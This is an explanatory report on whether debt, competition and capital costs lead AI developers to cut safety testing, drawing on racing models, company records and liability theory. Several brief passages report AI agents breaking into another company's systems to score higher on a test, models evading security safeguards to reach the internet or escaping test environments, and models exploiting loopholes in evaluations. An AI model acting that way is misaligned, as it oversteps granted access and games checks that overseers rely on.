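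Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. A slower developer also spends longer with each risky AI system, which offsets some of the benefit. A catastrophe at any one of the three developers wipes out the value for all of them.

Finally, developers compete for a commercial prize, and finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning it. A developer that finishes a year before two rivals who tie with each other has a 55% chance, compared with 33% if all three finish together.

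If one of three racing developers waits another month, it loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money arrives later, and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. By waiting alone, it removes only a third of the danger that all three could remove by waiting together. So it waits only if a month's delay by all three would raise the chance of survival by about 3 × 2.75%, or 8.25% (from 50% to 54%, for example). Under a common rule that slows everyone equally, nobody's chance of winning the prize changes, so each developer loses only the 0.25% and would accept far more delay.

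| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model, which Gan took from a scenario by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the value of a head start at the level that would make them do so. The model therefore can't predict how fast developers will race, only how much they would slow down if the reasons for racing disappeared.

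Slowing down helps less if the danger is smaller to begin with. When Gan assumed a 25% chance of catastrophe for racing developers, the common rule lowered it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. If the assumed chance is below about 12%, no value for a head start can explain why developers would spend exactly half their computing on research.

The prize's share of the danger is also hard to determine. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after each developer takes full account of the danger its own research creates closes only 39%. Neither percentage is the true share, because the prize and developers' failure to fully account for that danger multiply each other's effects.

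Requiring more safety research lowers the risk, but developers offset part of the gain by doing more capability research. If every developer had to spend 25% of its computing on safety, developers would raise capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. Similarly, the software firm in the earlier example used the benefit of patching to launch sooner.

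### When only one developer slows down

In Gan's model, one developer's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If one of the three developers cuts the share of its computing used for research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. By Gan's formula, those two then finish about two months later. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement from applying the same limit to all three. With a milder limit of 10%, one developer acting alone lowers the chance to 68%, compared with 52% under a common rule.

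A voluntary promise to follow the common rule would not last either, since each developer would gain by speeding up again. By the same reasoning, Gan concluded that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, would not slow the race.

### What debt would add

Gan's model includes neither debt nor the cost of chips. The developers race because of the prize and because they share the danger, so the model isolates the race from any pressure to recover capital.

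Gan's formula allows a rough estimate of the effect of debt. In the main case, the prize is worth three times as much as a developer without it. Suppose each developer is worth 1 without the prize and owes lenders 0.5, which it can repay whether it wins or loses. Its owners then have only 0.5 to protect, but the prize is still worth 3 to them. They would wait a month only if doing so improved survival by at least about 10.8%, up from 8.3% without the debt.

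That is slightly more than the effect of adding a fourth developer, which raises capability research to the 95% ceiling and the chance of catastrophe to 81%. Debt would therefore add about six percentage points to a risk that was already 75%. The number depends on Gan's assumptions, but the result suggests that debt matters less once developers are already racing for a large prize.

A shortage of cash could even slow the race. The developers in Gan's model earn nothing from serving customers during the race, whereas real developers earn most of their revenue that way. A developer with a large bill due might move computing power from research to paying customers. That would slow its progress towards dangerous capabilities, but it might also leave less money and computing power for safety tests.

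### Rivals that can watch each other

Developers in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it for the whole race, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

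If running ahead of safety carries little danger, both firms race. If the danger is high, they can agree to advance only as fast as safety does, and racing regardless is no longer a stable outcome. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples falls in this middle range. Two equally advanced firms each earn 0.40 per unit of starting profit if both advance at the pace of safety work, compared with 0.345 if both race. But a firm slightly ahead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340. Both firms would prefer to slow down together, but neither can bring that about alone.

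A firm can also break the agreement in secret if its rival sees only the models it has released. Suppose, in the same example, that the danger is constant whenever the firms' capabilities are ahead of safety. A firm earns 0.40 by keeping the agreement. If it races secretly, it earns 0.395 when its rival finds out after half a unit of time (the units are arbitrary) and 0.410 when the rival takes a full unit. The agreement therefore holds with the shorter delay but not with the longer one.

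Information about rivals helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas it made disaster more likely in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival cheats, which gives each firm a reason not to cheat. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose a safety level only once, so learning about a rival can only tempt them to take more risk.

Developing AI costs nothing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so these firms also race without any capital to recover. But firms in the model that put more weight on early profit keep to a safe pace under a narrower range of conditions, unless the danger is constant. A developer with large payments due soon might also put more weight on early profit, so financial pressure could turn a stable agreement into a race.

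In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) is more pessimistic about whether danger deters anyone. Suppose a firm expects its rival to deploy a risky AI unless the firm deploys one first. Whoever deploys first has an 80% chance of winning 100 and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each firm loses 1,000.

- deploy first: 80% × 100 − 20% × 1,000 = −120
- let the rival go first: 80% × 0 − 20% × 1,000 = −200

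The firm deploys even though it expects to lose, because waiting is worse. Deploying beats waiting by 80 whether the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 or 1 million, so a bigger disaster would not deter it. This result holds only if the rival is certain to go ahead and would be just as dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can reduce the danger by slowing down together, so greater danger makes them more careful. Real developers probably fall between the two models, since they can see some of what their rivals do but can't be sure that a rival would wait.

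### The number of rivals and the price of computing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

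The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few competitors, extra resources can make the outcome safer because firms can afford both speed and safety, but in a crowded market they would make it more dangerous. A shortage of money could therefore harm safety in this model too, but only in markets with few firms.

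Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are also more hopeful than Gan about a single firm's restraint. In their model, if one firm can convince the others that it will go slowly, they slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down, speed up or not react, depending on how large the prize is compared with the rest of what they own. In Gan's main case, they don't react to a very small slowdown.

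*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. When computing power is more expensive, they have less of it for both, but a less capable system may also be easier to make safe.

If a developer has to halve the computing it uses for both performance and safety, typical values from the model imply that performance falls by 29%. The cut in safety work by itself also lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by 29%, but a weaker system is easier to make safe. The odds rise by 19% overall if safety gets much harder as performance improves, and fall by 16% if it gets only slightly harder.

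Expensive computing therefore doesn't always make developers careless, and may make them more careful. But this result applies to computing that a developer hasn't bought yet, not computing it has already promised to pay for.

Jensen and colleagues also studied subsidies that make computing cheaper for one developer. A small subsidy can make the race more dangerous, while a very large one puts the developer so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. Where performance and safety conflict strongly, helping a weaker developer catch up is usually a mistake, because close rivals cut more corners on safety. Subsidising the more cautious developer works reliably only if it is much more cautious than its rivals.

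### Customers who pay for accidents

Competition can also make firms spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use the same chatbot model to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers or the agency pays a penalty. Each agency can pay for extra safety training, and the provider can make the model safer and charge more for it.

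Tsoy found that competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Part of that gain is its rivals' loss, so the investment is worth less to the industry as a whole than to the business making it.

However, more competitors don't always mean more safety. Suppose the agencies offer fairly similar services and doubling the safety training data halves the accidents. By Tsoy's formulas, each of two competing agencies would aim for 15% more safety training than the industry would choose for it, and each of five would aim for 53% more. But each of the five would still aim for 17% less than each of the two, because it has fewer customers and earns less from avoiding accidents. The provider may also invest too little, since it captures only part of the benefit.

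In both Gan's and Tsoy's models, companies overspend on whatever wins customers from a rival, which is speed for Gan's developers and safety for Tsoy's businesses. Safety helps a business compete in Tsoy's model because the business pays for its own accidents. The difference matches the earlier finding that competition improves the kinds of quality that buyers can see and care about.

Tsoy's result applies to faults such as bad advice or offensive replies, and the model excludes catastrophic risks. The main version of the model also has only one AI developer, so it shows how competition among that developer's customers affects safety, not how competition among developers does.

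### People playing a race game

Evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simple race. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them forward by 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. A player who always chose the unsafe option faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round.

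The analysis covered 338 participants. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose the unsafe option about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%.

The clearest other pattern was that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option right after their rival had. For players who were level in the race, a rival's unsafe choice raised the odds of an unsafe choice by a factor of about 1.8 to 1.9. People who began with an unsafe choice were also more likely to make unsafe choices later.

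The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to the unsafe one. This result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen the unsafe option while their rival chose the safe one, the estimates suggest that being behind made another unsafe choice slightly less likely.

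The researchers didn't predict these patterns, so another experiment would need to confirm them. The players also risked only their own winnings, while a careless AI developer can harm people outside the race. Still, responding to a rival's last move, as the players did, can sustain either outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. If managers react the same way, one developer's rushed release could lead others to rush, including those under no pressure to recover capital.

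## What AI developers have done with testing and release dates

Each channel through which the need to recover capital might reduce safety predicts something about how AI developers test and release their models.

| Channel | Prediction for AI developers |
|---|---|
| Debt and shortage of cash | Financially weaker developers cut more corners, especially before a large payment |
| Overworked equipment and staff | Testing gets worse when several launches come close together |
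| Competition | Developers loosen safety rules that cost them customers |
| Early launch | Testing gets shorter when a rival is about to launch |
| Cheap repair | Developers release hosted models early and publish safety reports late, but take more care with models they can't take back |

Company documents, named witnesses and anonymous reports provide evidence about these predictions. The documents are reliable on dates and rules, but companies choose what to publish.

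### Less time for testers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report relied on eight anonymous people familiar with the matter. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The word "reckless" came from an unnamed tester.

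METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it tested the model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software, and that more effort would probably have revealed stronger abilities. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

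METR's statement confirms that one tester was short of time on one launch, but not that testing time fell generally from months to days. Some of that fall could be harmless, because automated tests are quick and a new model may differ little from the last one. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. This makes reliable testing harder, which is a reason to allow more time for it.

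City AM links OpenAI's cuts to testing time to competition from Google, Meta and xAI. This is plausible, but nobody has published a comparison of OpenAI's testing times just before rivals' launches with those in quieter months, so the prediction about early launch remains untested. Fixed payments for computing are a weaker explanation, since the cuts came five months before the news of OpenAI's contract with Oracle. But OpenAI was already losing money, so it may still have wanted revenue quickly.

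### Safety rules that change with the competition

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most of these rules were voluntary, so companies could change them when following them became expensive.

OpenAI published the second version of its framework on 15 April 2025 and released o3, its first launch under that version, the next day. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's framework of October 2024, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, had a similar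 clause in a footnote, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards in such a case on the grounds that its own models would add little to the danger.

The reasoning resembles Tan's model, in which a firm deploys a risky AI because it is certain that its rival will. If a dangerous model is already on sale, strict safeguards on a second one prevent less harm, but its developer still loses customers. However, a developer has to judge for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable to its own, and it stands to gain by deciding that they aren't. These clauses are evidence that developers expect competition to make safeguards costly. They don't show that either company has used the exception, and they don't mention debt.

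OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. This promise works against pressure to cut safety corners. Felstead (2025) quotes it in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, but argues that fierce competition may still distort how companies weigh the costs and benefits of safety.

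Anthropic revised its safety policy at least twice in ways that made it easier to satisfy. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, so that the standard no longer required protecting a model's weights from theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. The timing fits the prediction that developers loosen rules when they become costly. But Anthropic also released Opus 4 with new safeguards against helping people make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models could help people make such weapons.

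The February 2026 revision, version 3.0, went further by dropping the commitment in earlier versions to pause if Anthropic could not make a more capable model safe enough. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead.

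Kaplan spoke on the record and blamed competition. He might not have mentioned financial pressure even if it had played a part, but a shortage of cash is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic had announced $30 billion of new investment less than two weeks earlier.

### Late safety reports and independent grades

Developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card, with each major model. Comparing the reports' dates is a simple way to test whether financially weaker companies are slower to publish them.

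| Model | Launch | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | About three weeks |
| OpenAI's o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Six weeks |

Google, financially by far the strongest of the three companies, published its report about three weeks late and said in its defence that the March release was experimental. OpenAI and xAI were both losing money, but OpenAI published on time (OpenAI, 2025) and xAI was the slowest of the three. Three launches are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI has been late at other times. For example, it launched its research tool Deep Research about three weeks before publishing the system card.

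Late publication fits the prediction about cheap repair better than the one about debt, because all three companies hosted these models themselves and could still change them after launch. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, since a company may finish testing before launch and take longer to write up the results.

Independent safety grades also show no clear split between rich and poor companies. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an edition of its *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of experts graded companies' safety practices.

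| Developer | Grade | Finances at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Losing money |
| OpenAI | C+ | Losing money |
| Google DeepMind | C | Parent company highly profitable |
| xAI | D | Losing money |
| Meta | D | Highly profitable |

Anthropic and OpenAI both got better grades than Google and Meta, which have stronger finances. This is evidence against weak finances being the main cause of poor safety practice. However, the grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, and they don't measure how many dangerous faults remain in a model. A company founded by people worried about AI risk may also write better policies whatever its finances.

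### What employees have said

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), resigned in May 2024. He said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to Windows Central. He also wrote that his team had struggled to get enough computing for its research. This could be because scarce chips made safety work more expensive, but it could also be because OpenAI cared little about the research. Leike was senior and spoke on the record, but he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor.

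Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build more capable successors. A few days before the protest, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

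In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. One criticism, reported in The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), was that the companies were asking the government to stop work they could in theory stop themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the statement, compared the possible acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that developers had to coordinate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer would be better off if all of them slowed down, but none gains by slowing down alone.

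These witnesses mostly blame the race between companies. They know how the work is done, but many may know little about their employer's finances. A tester who has five days instead of thirty may not know whether a rival's launch or a large bill caused the short deadline.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced several steps to slow Anthropic down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The best known was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a model, and Anthropic had postponed it to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay.

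Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters for detecting misuse were not good enough. It had limited its own staff's use of another model while it continued testing, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Nolan adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

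Nearly all of this relies on one named witness, who runs the company he is describing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one group of models and been about to use its chips for later training stages anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. METR and other outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees, so they may be able to check.

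Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. How much the delay cost depends on how Anthropic used its chips in the meantime. Anthropic was short of computing power, so postponing a large training run may have freed chips for paying customers and saved money at first. Anthropic would lose revenue later if a rival released its next model first. Pausing general release probably reduced revenue sooner, because Anthropic already had models it could have sold.

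Shareholders did not seem to mind, as the shares closed up 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If investors had been pressing above all for quick returns, the price should have fallen. But the rise may have had another cause, since rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a new way to break encryption.

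Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading. The delay is consistent with theories of debt and cash shortage, which predict that a company that has just raised so much money can afford to wait. It is stronger evidence against the idea that competition always forces a developer to go as fast as it can.

The six-week delay may do little to slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, including work on better ways to train the next model.

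Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that if the company continued this practice, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait itself because the wait applies to every new model. However, researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse.

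These estimates measure how much later powerful AI arrives, whereas Anthropic said it wanted the time for security and alignment. Six weeks of work by a much larger safety team could reduce the danger considerably even if the next model's capabilities arrived only three days late. But outsiders can't yet tell how much safer the model will be.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company makes short-term sacrifices for safety on some occasions but not others. When Anthropic suggested a global slowdown in June 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the suggestion was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The November delay counts somewhat against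 his view. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had a more lasting objection to Anthropic's earlier, temporary changes of pace. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs pacing that others can predict and verify, instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Other models that developers held back

OpenAI has also stopped or postponed work, despite its weaker finances. Besides cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, it paused training in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the pause, so this evidence also comes from someone with an interest in the matter. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after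 one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

These decisions by OpenAI show that a shortage of cash does not always lead a developer to press on. But the two delays in training followed alarming incidents, and the cancellation followed bad test results. Even a company interested only in money might stop at that point, to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers. OpenAI's behavior when the warning signs are weak and a delay is expensive would be a better test.

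Some restrictions were not the developers' choice. In June 2026, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Counting these as voluntary delays would overestimate how cautious the companies were.

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to company figures reported in The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Customers could see the drop, and some want a model that is good at security work, so competition alone would have pushed Moonshot to keep the higher score.

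Moonshot published the model's weights soon afterwards, so its choice fits the prediction that developers take more care when they can't fix a fault later. But the precaution was limited, because the new model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored only 33%, and anyone with the weights could try to train the missing skills back in.

### Why the record can't isolate financial pressure

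There are too few developers for a convincing comparison. If researchers compared four developers and found that the two with the weakest finances tested their models for the shortest time, there would be a one in six chance of seeing that result by luck, because there are six ways to choose two companies out of four. With eight developers, four of them financially weak, the chance of the same split would be only one in 70. The real record doesn't show even the four-developer pattern, since Google's safety report was late and Meta's grade was poor, though both companies have strong finances.

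Kini and colleagues could compare companies that had large debts due during the financial crisis with companies that did not. But every frontier AI developer has rivals, so there is no way to observe how an indebted developer would behave without competition, or how developers would compete if none of them had chips to pay for.

Nobody can count the faults that developers have not found. CyberScoop reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies turned out to have escaped from internal test environments. Such incidents have happened at both rich and poor companies, but a company that watches its models closely will discover more of them. A developer that never delays a release may have safe models, or it may not be looking for faults.

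Finally, a developer's mission, its rivalry with other companies and its finances often give it reasons to do the same thing. Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry more effectively if it leads, so its mission gives it a reason to keep up with its rivals. It also has to keep up to retain customers and pay for the computing it has ordered. All three motives can also favour a delay, since a serious accident would harm the public, drive customers away and make it harder to raise money. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, but "commercial incentives" covers both the wish to beat a rival and the need to pay bills.

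### Data that would separate the causes

Researchers would first need to know when each developer began and finished testing each model, how long it had planned to test, and what it did about any faults it found. They could then compare the testing dates with the dates of rivals' launches and the developer's large payments.

Suppose two developers normally test for 30 days. When a rival launches a new model, the developer with no large bill to pay cuts its testing to 20 days, while the one with a computing payment due next month cuts it to 12. The rival's launch would explain the 10 days that both developers cut, and the payment would be the most likely explanation for the 8 more days that the second developer cut. Researchers could check this by comparing how much each developer cut its testing after earlier rival launches, when neither had a payment due.

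A developer might also keep the same testing period but give its testers fewer chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and that an independent auditor check the figures. The disclosures would show how much goes to serving customers, making models more capable, filters against misuse, and other research, including safety. If safety's share fell and the customers' share rose whenever a payment approached, a shortage of cash would be the likely cause. Competition between developers would be a better explanation if safety's share fell because research on new capabilities took more.

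An outside evaluator could estimate hidden faults by testing every new model after its release, using the same number of hours and the same amount of computing power each time. The number of serious faults it found would then depend much less on how hard each developer had looked for them.

Under its contracts, Anthropic's computing bills will rise sharply from late 2027. Researchers who began recording testing times at Anthropic and Google now could see whether Anthropic's shorten when the larger payments start, and whether Google's, which don't depend on those payments, shorten by as much.

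## Liability, insurance and financial guarantees

A developer that had to pay for all the harm its models cause would have a financial reason to test them properly. Suppose it can choose from three safety measures that cost $10 million each. The first would cut expected harm by $50 million, the second by another $20 million and the third by another $6 million. If the developer pays for the harm, it buys only the first two. That is also the right amount of safety for society, because the third costs more than the harm it prevents.

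The two main liability rules are strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever its product causes harm, and negligence, under which it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under either rule, the firm's incentive to take care depends on its having enough money to pay.

### Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause

A judgment-proof firm is one whose assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a firm disregards any liability beyond the value of its assets. It therefore takes on too many risky activities and may spend too little on safety.

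Suppose a firm worth 100 has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000, and can halve that chance by spending 10. Expected harm would fall from 100 to 50, so society would gain 50 at a cost of 10. But the owners can't lose more than the firm is worth, so under strict liability they expect:

- spend: 95% × (100 − 10) = 85.5
- don't spend: 90% × 100 = 90

The firm doesn't spend, and would do so only if it were worth more than 190, or more than 760 if the same improvement cost 40. Debt has the same effect as a lack of assets, so a firm with assets of 300 and debts of 200 makes the same choice as a debt-free firm worth 100.

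A negligence rule gives a stronger incentive, because a firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing even if there is an accident. If a court would treat spending 10 as reasonable care, any firm worth more than 100 would spend it. MacMinn (2002) cautions in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that the comparison between the two rules depends on whether care requires money, as it does here, or only effort, as in Shavell's model.

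Insurance can correct the incentive if the insurer charges according to risk. A policy that covers the full 1,000 would cost 100 if the firm doesn't spend and 50 if it does, ignoring the insurer's own costs.

| | Owners' value if the firm spends 10 | Owners' value if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 85.5 | 90 |
| Full insurance, premium depends on risk | 40 | 0 |
| Full insurance, flat premium of 75 | 15 | 25 |

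With a premium that depends on risk, the firm keeps 40 if it spends and nothing if it does not, so it spends. But it expects 90 without insurance, since most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. It would never buy this policy voluntarily, so the law would have to make it compulsory.

Compulsory insurance can make a firm less careful if the insurer can't observe its precautions. With a flat premium, the firm gains nothing from any safety measure, whereas without insurance it would have paid up to about 5 for the measure here. Shavell gives the example of a power company that trains its nuclear operators less thoroughly because its insurer can't judge the training.

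Governments can instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, but this shuts out some firms that ought to operate. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of harm but has an expected harm of only $100,000. A firm that could easily pay $100,000 might not have $2 million. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that compulsory insurance can also exclude firms with few assets.

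Shavell's 1986 article also discusses making other parties liable, such as a parent company. This helps if those parties have assets to lose and can control what the firm does. Making lenders liable would similarly give them a reason to ask about tests that protect only people outside the firm.

### Bonds for Texas oil and gas producers

Some of the best evidence that financial guarantees work comes from Texas. Drillers are supposed to seal wells that stop producing, because unsealed wells can leak methane and pollute groundwater. Sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A small company could avoid that cost by going bankrupt and leaving the well to the state.

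In June 2001 Texas passed a law that made every producer provide a financial guarantee, usually a bond, which is a promise by an outside firm to pay if the producer doesn't. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers couldn't choose when the rule reached them. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this change to measure the effect of making it harder to escape liability through bankruptcy. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives these results for the industry as a whole:

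| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Unsealed wells that departing firms left behind, per lease | −65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | −25% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from wells), per active drilling rig | −69% |

Part of the improvement came from firms closing. In the year the bonds took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry, up from 17% the year before. The share stayed at 7% among the largest fifth. Small producers that remained cut their output by about 5% when they had to post a bond. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set premiums according to a driller's safety record and ability to pay for damage. The small drillers with the worst records left, and production shifted to larger and more careful firms.

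The evidence is strongest for abandoned wells and small firms. Large drillers' violations did not change, as the theory predicts, since these firms could already pay for their damage. The blowout figure is less certain because the records cover the whole state and can't show which firms improved. Using Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimated fall in blowouts from 69% to 51%. The violation and blowout figures also count from June 2001, nine months before any firm had to comply. Firms may have prepared early, but something else could also have changed. Boomhower checked the other rules that Texas introduced in those two years and found them mostly procedural.

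Guarantees also have to be large enough to cover the cleanup. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that the bonds required in 11 of 13 states did not cover the average cost of sealing an abandoned well. In Texas, the bill for abandoned wells has reached a record $202 million. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) attributes this to more wells, deeper wells and higher costs.

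Large companies can also pass their liabilities to firms that can't pay. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) describes a study of four states in which large companies transferred low-value wells to smaller, less profitable companies, with greater risk to the environment. An AI developer could similarly shift liability by selling a risky model through a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law held the parent liable.

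### Capped liability for nuclear accidents

A nuclear accident could cost far more than a bond or an ordinary insurance policy would cover. The US responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the owners of nuclear plants have to pay and makes them share the cost of a large accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owner of each site must buy $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the rest, up to about $166 million per reactor including a final surcharge.

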